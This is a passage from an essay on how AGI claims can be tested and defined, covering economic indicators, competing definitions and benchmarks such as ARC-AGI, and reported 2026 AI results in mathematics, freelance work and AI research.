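Puzzles alone can't establish the reality claim, because they deliberately leave out most mental work. The new tasks would also have to come from fields such as bookkeeping and hospital planning, and someone would have to choose those fields before seeing the results. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) gives a low mark for generality to any definition that lets the claimant choose or adjust the tasks when making the claim.

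Economic data provide a test that nobody can practise for. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed ways to detect whether computing and AI were about to make growth accelerate sharply. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows twelve indicators, including productivity, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. For each indicator, researchers use data up to 2019 to simulate the range of values they would expect without a transformation. A value in the top 5 percent of that range is strong evidence of transformation, one in the next 15 percent is mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20 percent is contradictory evidence.

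Setting the thresholds in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But even if nothing unusual were happening and the simulations were perfect, an average of 2.4 of the twelve indicators would show mild or strong evidence by chance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also deliberately counts the continuation of some old trends as evidence, because its simulations hold each trend flat after 2010. If capital's share of income had been rising for decades for other reasons and kept rising, that rise could count as strong evidence of a transformation. It would be likely with or without AGI, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

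Some indicators could also rise because investors believe in AGI. A boom in data centres increases electricity use and spending on computers whether or not the AI systems they run work well. Faster growth in output per worker would be better evidence if it appeared among AI companies' customers and not just in the AI companies' own sales. Weak growth would at first be poor evidence against AGI, because Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that factories, hospitals and offices take decades to adapt. It would become stronger evidence the longer such systems were in wide use.

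The test of independent judgement needs judges who gain nothing from either answer. This excludes AI company employees and critics whose income depends on books about AI hype. It may also exclude university researchers, since Goldman warns that a whole field may exaggerate its findings to attract funding. A better panel might include accountants and hospital planners, who would set unfamiliar problems from their own work and judge the answers without knowing which came from a machine.

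### Testing the power claim

A shifting definition is weak evidence for the power claim, because honest researchers change their definitions too. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) says the criteria keep changing as AI systems master tasks that once seemed to require human intelligence. The timing of a change and who benefits from it matter more. Suppose a company will receive a billion dollars when it builds AGI, and it relaxes the agreed test after its model narrowly fails. That change is much easier to explain by money than by science. A change that cost the company the payment would be evidence against the power claim.

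Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may revise the definition. Any revision should apply only to future results. These rules apply to critics too. Belsunces Gonçalves says that promoters always place AGI just beyond reach. If a company then announces that AGI has arrived, a critic can call that hype as well. A critic who would count both the delay and the announcement as evidence for the power claim hasn't set a test for it.

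*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test that political scientists use to judge whether one event caused another, and these are useful for grading evidence about privileges. A "straw in the wind" test makes a claim only slightly more or less likely. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates a claim, but passing one gives it little support. Passing a "smoking gun" test confirms a claim, but failing one doesn't eliminate it. A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, but such tests are rare in practice.

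Suppose a minister exempts an AI company from a planning law. If talk of AGI helped cause this, the minister must have heard it before making the decision, so checking whether they had is a hoop test. A memo in which the minister grants the exemption because the company is building AGI would be a smoking gun. Even so, the minister might have decided months earlier to help the company for the sake of local jobs, then chosen AGI as a grander reason. Earlier drafts or the treatment of a car factory that asked for the same exemption could show this. But if the minister needed the grander reason to get the exemption through parliament, talk of AGI still helped cause it.

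Anyone counting privileges should count restrictions as well, since talk of AGI can lead to both.

The test of concentration needs an estimate of what would have happened without the story. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, explain why a few large firms might dominate AI anyway. Training a model costs a great deal, while each use of it costs little, so the average cost falls as the number of uses rises:

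average cost = F/q + v

A firm's average cost is F/q + v, where F is the fixed cost of training, q is the quantity sold and v is the cost of producing each unit. One estimate puts the cost of the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 at $130 million. In late 2024 OpenAI charged about $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text), which people estimated to be close to its running cost. If we combine these figures for illustration, a firm that sold a trillion tokens would have an average cost of $140 per million tokens. A firm that sold a hundred times as many would have an average cost of $11.30, so the smaller firm would struggle to compete even if nobody had heard of AGI.

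We can't simply subtract economies of scale, though, because the AGI story may help create them. Korinek and Vipra think that many companies have entered the market because they expect great technological advances and rewards. If a belief in AGI persuades investors to fund larger training runs, it raises the fixed cost F and makes it harder for small firms to survive. The same belief also leads investors to fund new competitors, which reduces concentration. A fair test would therefore estimate how much investors would have spent if they had expected only better office software.

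### Two errors about interests and truth

Someone profiting from a claim does not show that it is false. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. That is a good reason to give less weight to a company's favourable report. But a financial interest usually weakens the report as evidence for the drug without making it evidence against the drug. Companies may also mainly fund studies of drugs that already look promising, which could explain some of the difference without any bias.

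When a source has a stake in a claim, it makes sense to look for another source that doesn't. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a company's interest in how AGI is defined doesn't make its definition false, but does make it less suitable as a public standard, just as people would distrust a safety standard written by the firm it was meant to regulate.

A story can have political effects even if it is true. A mayor can use a real flood to suspend the building rules for a friend's company, and the suspension is easier to defend because the flood is real. Similarly, proof that AGI was near could make a government more willing to exempt AI companies from ordinary rules.

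### Nuclear power in the United States and South Korea

Nuclear power worked as a technology and also helped to justify authority. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares how the governments of the United States and South Korea presented it. The American government described nuclear power as a potentially runaway technology that needed "containment", and presented itself as the responsible regulator. In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development". The state imported nuclear technology and built it into its scientific and political practices as part of a plan for national progress.

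The physics of fission was the same in both countries, so it can't explain why one government claimed authority as a guardian and the other as a builder. Jasanoff and Kim argue that these pictures of the future also supported very different responses to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the stories, because the two countries also differed in wealth and political system. But it shows that a reactor can produce electricity while the story told about it supports a particular kind of state.

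The American case resembles the critics' account of AI companies as reluctant guardians. Barkett argues that AI companies are now in a similar position to the governments in the nuclear case, because they have the technical ability and money to define AGI. The governments had less freedom to define success, because anyone with access to a power station's meter could see whether it was producing electricity.

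## Whether AGI can be defined and measured

AGI has no agreed measure, so people can announce that it has arrived without saying how they know. Jensen Huang did so again in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold.

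AGI has many definitions, and the main ones differ on what a machine has to be good at, whom to compare it with, and whether great strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most mathematical definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which Shane Legg wrote with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter before co-founding DeepMind. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for being right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and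 may change the guess.

An agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, stands for the agent's "universal intelligence".
- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
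- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

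Deep Blue does very badly on this measure. It earns a high reward in chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude program that only recorded which actions had led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings of digits and print the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. But that short program would itself describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the original measure only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and tries to approximate it.

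A harder problem, which a good approximation wouldn't solve, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or what Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". They reply that changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and that this number is small for any reasonable machine. But K is an exponent, so even 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could design a language in which one very short command meant "chess", and Deep Blue would then appear highly intelligent. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the right choice of machine can make any software agent optimal.

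*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few at or below 100. Even without these difficulties, the formula would only rank agents, without setting a score at which AGI begins.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Legg later co-wrote *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which reviewed nine earlier definitions and proposed a more practical scheme, a grid called "Levels of AGI". Its rows measure performance and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones.

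| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
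| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet (superintelligence) |

To reach a level in the general column, a system has to perform at that level on most mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't need a body, and its internal workings don't matter. It also doesn't have to be deployed, since law or custom might prevent the use of a capable system. Not requiring deployment answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than the machine.

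People can look at the same model and disagree about whether it is AGI because they set the bar at different levels of the grid. Morris and colleagues assign level 1 to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI is already here, level 2 to most traditional definitions, and level 4 to OpenAI's charter.

The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate writers. If the tasks include professional ones, no individual reaches even level 2, because nobody matches the median accountant at accounting, the median translator at translation and so on through most occupations. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks apply a much easier standard by comparing a model with one person.

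However, Morris and colleagues don't say which tasks belong in the test or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high, but probably not 100 percent. Until someone settles both questions, two laboratories acting in good faith could put the same model on different rows. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports another objection, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who think generality comes in degrees and propose replacing the two columns with five levels of generality.

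Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Evaluators would give secret, independently checked tasks to a system and to a large sample of people, then report how the system ranked among the people on each faculty.

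The comparison group is now a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, so a system no longer has to match lawyers at law. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample, but this standard is more demanding than it may sound. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it must be well below half.

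Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method only with hypothetical systems. They say existing tests have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody could yet produce a full profile of a real model.

### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* gives scores for real models. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it in October 2025 with more than thirty others, including Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt, who disagree about much else. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They score models in ten domains, each worth up to 10 points.

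| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total out of 100** | **27** | **57** |

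The project's website gives the same two totals. They are a poor guide to the present because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

The tasks are often simple, such as saying what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete or recalling a story encountered some time ago. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out economic value because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. The same objection applies to the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. Aguilera Briones rates the definition highly for breadth because psychologists fixed the domains in advance, so a company can't drop the ones its model fails. But he finds it unclear whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

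Memory causes the most trouble for attempts to define and measure AGI. Models can make up for poor long-term memory by rereading a huge amount of text or searching a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that looking up a historical date doesn't show that a model remembers it. Whether such a system has long-term memory depends partly on whether its tools count as part of the model.

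### How the average changes the verdict

Suppose a system scores 90 out of 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The ordinary, or arithmetic, average is

(9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

(90^9 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The same test results can make a system look close to AGI or nowhere near it, depending on how the scores are averaged. With an arithmetic mean, strength in one domain can compensate for weakness in another, whereas with a geometric mean, a score of zero in any domain makes the overall score zero.

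*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic average. With the geometric mean, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0 because neither earned any points for storing long-term memories, so the measure would show no progress between them. The geometric mean is also very sensitive near zero. If the imaginary system improved from 0 to 1 in its worst domain, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 57, while its arithmetic average would rise from 81 to 81.1. Few people would think that a one-point gain in one domain had made the system that much better.

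Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. A system that scored 90 percent on speed would earn 9 points, even if it could retain nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this, warning that a system could total 90 percent with no long-term memory storage and be badly impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. But they also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits badly with adding up separate scores.

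The best formula for combining scores depends on the use. A translator who forgets each document after finishing it could still do good work, so an arithmetic average might be fair. Someone planning a hospital's staffing needs to remember last week's decisions, and excellent mathematics won't make up for forgetting them.

### Chollet's measure and the ARC-AGI results

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks it is a mistake to measure abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, whereas intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

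Scores on the first test, ARC-AGI-1, stayed below 20 percent for five years, until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, in March. At launch, people could solve all the games, and the best AI scored 0.26 percent. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* described the test as the only general test of AI agents that models had not yet mastered.

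That lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent in September. At its maximum setting, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent.

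Astra's score fell to 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down as it plays. The 99.9 percent came from a set-up that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also used this more generous kind of set-up. ARC Prize thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard rules. So the verdict again depends on how much memory support counts as part of the system.

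"Efficiently" is also ambiguous. Counting actions measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, and by that measure Astra beats most people. It leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice used to train the model, though people also arrive with years of experience. It also leaves out money. A full run at Astra's maximum setting cost at least $17,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

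ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI. It said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard in response to Astra. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet has said that AGI will exist when nobody can create a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. This standard has an obvious weakness, because failing to think of such a test today doesn't show that nobody will think of one tomorrow.

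### Whether the tests measure general intelligence

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. A driving test has it if people who pass can usually drive. A short intelligence test can give some indication of a person's untested abilities because human abilities are correlated. For example, someone who does well at verbal puzzles tends to do well at spatial ones.

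Krakauer points out that "general intelligence" in psychology originally referred to a pattern in people's test scores and had nothing to do with the number of things a person can do. A single statistical factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in those scores. Krakauer looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as if they were people taking a set of tests. On five common benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models. On a set of four benchmarks, one factor accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning.

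The decline is suggestive at best, because the last group contained four models. The high figures are also doubtful because later models are better at nearly everything, so mixing old and new ones makes any two abilities look related, as Krakauer acknowledges. If machines' abilities are becoming less correlated, a high mark in mathematics predicts a model's other abilities less well than it used to, and testers will have to check each ability separately.

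This criticism is strongest against anyone who infers general intelligence from a few benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they use human categories as a list of requirements. If AGI means doing what people can do, the list can be right even if machine abilities don't cluster as human ones do. They also tell testers to rephrase questions, and don't treat success on any fixed set of questions as proof of an ability. Their list could still be incomplete, and they admit it omits physical skills and uses examples specific to English.

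According to Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Patrick Altmeyer and colleagues argued in 2024 that AGI researchers often present an engineering success without saying what hypothesis it tests, and that incentives lead them to neglect other explanations. Their example was research that claimed to have found a "world model" inside a language model. If researchers can work out where a city is from the numbers inside a model, the model might have something like a map. But writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so a simple table of which names appear together might reveal the locations too. Researchers need to rule out that explanation before they claim the model has an inner picture of the world.

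That is good advice, and it also applies to sceptics who claim to know what models can never do. It matters less for definitions based on performance. If a model can plan a delivery route through an unfamiliar city, the company using it may not care whether the model has an internal map of the city. Researchers still have to check that the model hadn't already seen the answer.

### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

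Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general to people only because they can't imagine the problems they are unable to solve. He doesn't doubt that machines will one day match people, but he objects to calling that general intelligence.

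Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but held that a brain, like a general-purpose computer, could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. People learned to play chess and build airliners, though they did not evolve to do either. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that one can infer little about real brains from what a brain could do with unlimited resources.

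Simple arithmetic supports LeCun about universal intelligence. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of inputs, and so 2^1024 different rules for answering them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. With 60 inputs, writing down a typical rule would take about 144 million gigabytes. No brain could learn more than a tiny fraction of such rules.

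But nearly all of them are lists of answers with no pattern to discover, and nobody would want to learn them. Legg and Hutter's weighting deals with the same difficulty by giving little credit for success in very complex environments. So Hassabis can call people general because they can learn a wide range of structured tasks. LeCun can reply that people notice only the kinds of structure that suit their brains.

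*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) sides with LeCun. It argues that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison" and not a proper theoretical property, because people differ greatly from one another and even a typical person is adapted to a narrow range of tasks. That description seems correct, but a comparison can be exact enough to use. Burnell and colleagues specify which people they would sample and what tools those people could have, so anyone could repeat the measurement. If AGI means an AI able to do roughly the full range of human mental work, LeCun's objection is mainly to the name.

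### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's main goal, however well someone defines it. They list six traps that they say talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** people use the same word and assume that they share a goal, when they mean different things by it.
- **Supercharging bad science:** vague goals make it easier to design weak experiments and to interpret almost any result as success.
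- **Presuming value-neutrality:** researchers treat a choice about which abilities matter as purely technical, although it depends on political and ethical values.
- **Goal lottery:** money, fashion or luck can make a goal popular without good scientific or social reasons for it.
- **Generality debt:** developers use a system's supposed flexibility as a reason to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
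- **Normalized exclusion:** people whom AI will affect, and experts from other fields, have little say in choosing its goals.

They recommend pursuing many specific goals and letting more people help choose them. They concede that Morris and colleagues go some way towards avoiding the traps with better definitions, but they think "intelligence" and "general" have such strong cultural associations that even careful definitions will feed hype. They add that AGI often appeals to people because it unites a whole field behind one vision, which is hard to combine with pursuing many goals.

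The gap between levels 1 and 4 of DeepMind's grid clearly shows the illusion of consensus. There is less evidence that aiming at AGI makes all six problems worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that the problems exist throughout AI research, but they don't compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that don't. Chasing high scores, one of their examples of a goal lottery, also happens with photo-recognition tests. A single goal can also produce useful disagreement. Much of the work on how to test memory or learning came from people trying to say what AGI would require.

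### Life, species and disputed definitions

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of "species". A well-known one puts animals in the same species if they can breed and produce fertile young. It doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, or for fossils, whose breeding nobody can observe. Biologists have proposed more than twenty alternatives, yet they still discover species and study how they arise, partly because they say which definition they are using. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that contested concepts can be useful, and give the example of privacy, where disagreement may even help the concept adapt to new technology.

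A disputed definition doesn't prevent a search either. Scientists disagree about what life is, including whether viruses count, but in 1976 NASA's two Viking landers looked for life on Mars. One experiment added nutrients containing radioactive carbon to the soil to see whether anything would consume them and give off radioactive gas. Gas appeared, as the experimenters had expected from living things. But another instrument found no sign of organic molecules from Mars itself, and most scientists concluded that a chemical reaction had produced the gas. The scientists had a clear test and good reasons to doubt what passing it meant, much as ARC Prize does with Astra.

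So the lack of an agreed definition doesn't make AGI an unscientific goal. A particular claim about AGI becomes unscientific when the person making it won't say what would count against it. But the comparison with biology is limited, because biologists could examine countless animals and plants while they argued about how to define a species. AI researchers have no undisputed example of AGI against which to check their definitions.

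Lawmakers don't always have to wait for experts to agree on a definition. The US Endangered Species Act has its own definition of "species", which includes subspecies and some distinct populations, because Congress wanted to protect them whatever biologists called them. Governments could write rules about AI in the same way, by naming the abilities that concern them. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that might arrive before AGI, including one that could engineer a pandemic virus and one that could attack a power grid. A government could test for either ability without deciding whether the system was generally intelligent.

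## What AI systems have been shown to do

Whichever definition of AGI people prefer, they have to apply it to what AI systems can do, which changed a great deal in 2026. That autumn, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, while chatbots from some of the same companies gave voters wrong information about how to vote.

### Computer-checked proofs

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence of new ability, because the solution to an unsolved problem could not have been in the training data. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a major conjecture about the 80-year-old unit distance problem. The problem is to find how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface.

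More famous problems were solved that autumn, and many of the proofs had a version for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument against the rules of logic. People still have to confirm that the statement Lean checked is the one they meant to prove, but that statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, in which someone has to set n switches so as to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods were known, but according to the hypothesis every method would sometimes need at least

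2^(δn) steps, for some fixed δ greater than 0

The new algorithm needs only 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is a quantity that grows more slowly than n. If, for example, that quantity were the square root of n, a puzzle with 10,000 switches would need about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^10,000 for trying every setting. Even 2^100 steps is far too many for any computer, and whether P equals NP remains an open question.

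Many researchers had built results on the exponential time hypothesis, so the AI systems were contradicting the literature they had learned from. Anthropic says in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's version came with a Lean proof and that people posted simpler proofs within days.

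A month later, both companies released AI-written proofs of a conjecture from the late 1970s, VP ≠ VNP, again with Lean versions. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, then

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 20-by-20 grid, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. To prove this, the AI systems had to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of.

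It is harder to say how much people contributed to the result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop infinite speeds. In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that it could if a smooth outside force acted on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reported that OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. They used AI heavily to produce it.

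OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument that other work depended on. It revised fourteen more that day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lean would have rejected an argument with such an error, so the proofs it has checked deserve more confidence than the rest.

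The results refute the idea that language models can only recombine what people have already written. They are weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics suits the way developers train models, in which a computer checks answers and rewards the model automatically, millions of times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

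### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on a broader range of paid work. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional eleven and a half hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree with one another more than 94 percent of the time.

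Mazeika and colleagues score AI agents on 230 projects that they keep private. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them, or about six. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent, or about 95. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

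*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay whose "y" is the vertical axis of a progress chart, argues that scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The results therefore do not show that agents became sixteen times as capable, since a small improvement in ability could have been enough for them to pass on many similar projects at once. A score of 100 percent is not the human score either, because a second freelancer would presumably do worse than the first on some projects, especially since the first chose which samples of past work to sell to the researchers.

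The test also leaves out much of what people do at work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required physical labour or dealing with other people, and those whose success takes time to judge. Planning a hospital's staffing would be excluded for at least two of those reasons. The remaining projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, which is still far broader than mathematics or programming alone.

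Epoch AI, a research group, ran a test closer to employment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. This is consistent with the freelance results, because a model can satisfy a client on two projects out of five and still be a poor employee. An employer needs to rely on most of the work without redoing it.

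### Research on AI

One reason for expecting AGI soon is that AI speeds up research on AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks its researchers gave them without anyone stepping in. From March to October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI notes that researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate, so improvement in the agents could account for only part of the increase.

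The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding jobs for inference, the process of running a finished model for its users. A person who could monitor training runs that well would probably fail less often at the coding.

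In a separate report two months earlier, OpenAI said researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, which adds some uncertainty to the figures.

Good research also depends on choosing experiments well. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this by giving models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carried them out. This meant that a model couldn't gain an advantage by writing better code. Twenty-four human experts attempted the problems too, with at least two on each, and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt:

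multiplier = computing time the best expert used / computing time the model used to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it needed less than half as much computing time for its experiments as the best experts did. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and at the bottom of that range the model would be only slightly better than them. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before then, but the scores they reach by the end of a run have kept improving at the old pace.

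Sherburn chose the problems in advance, and choosing a problem may be the hardest part of research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 percent of the time. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the model, since people trained in the same field can share prejudices, but the gap is large.

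A randomised trial gives better evidence that AI saves researchers time. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gave each participant eight working hours to make the same program run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and a program's running time is the sort of result a computer can measure.

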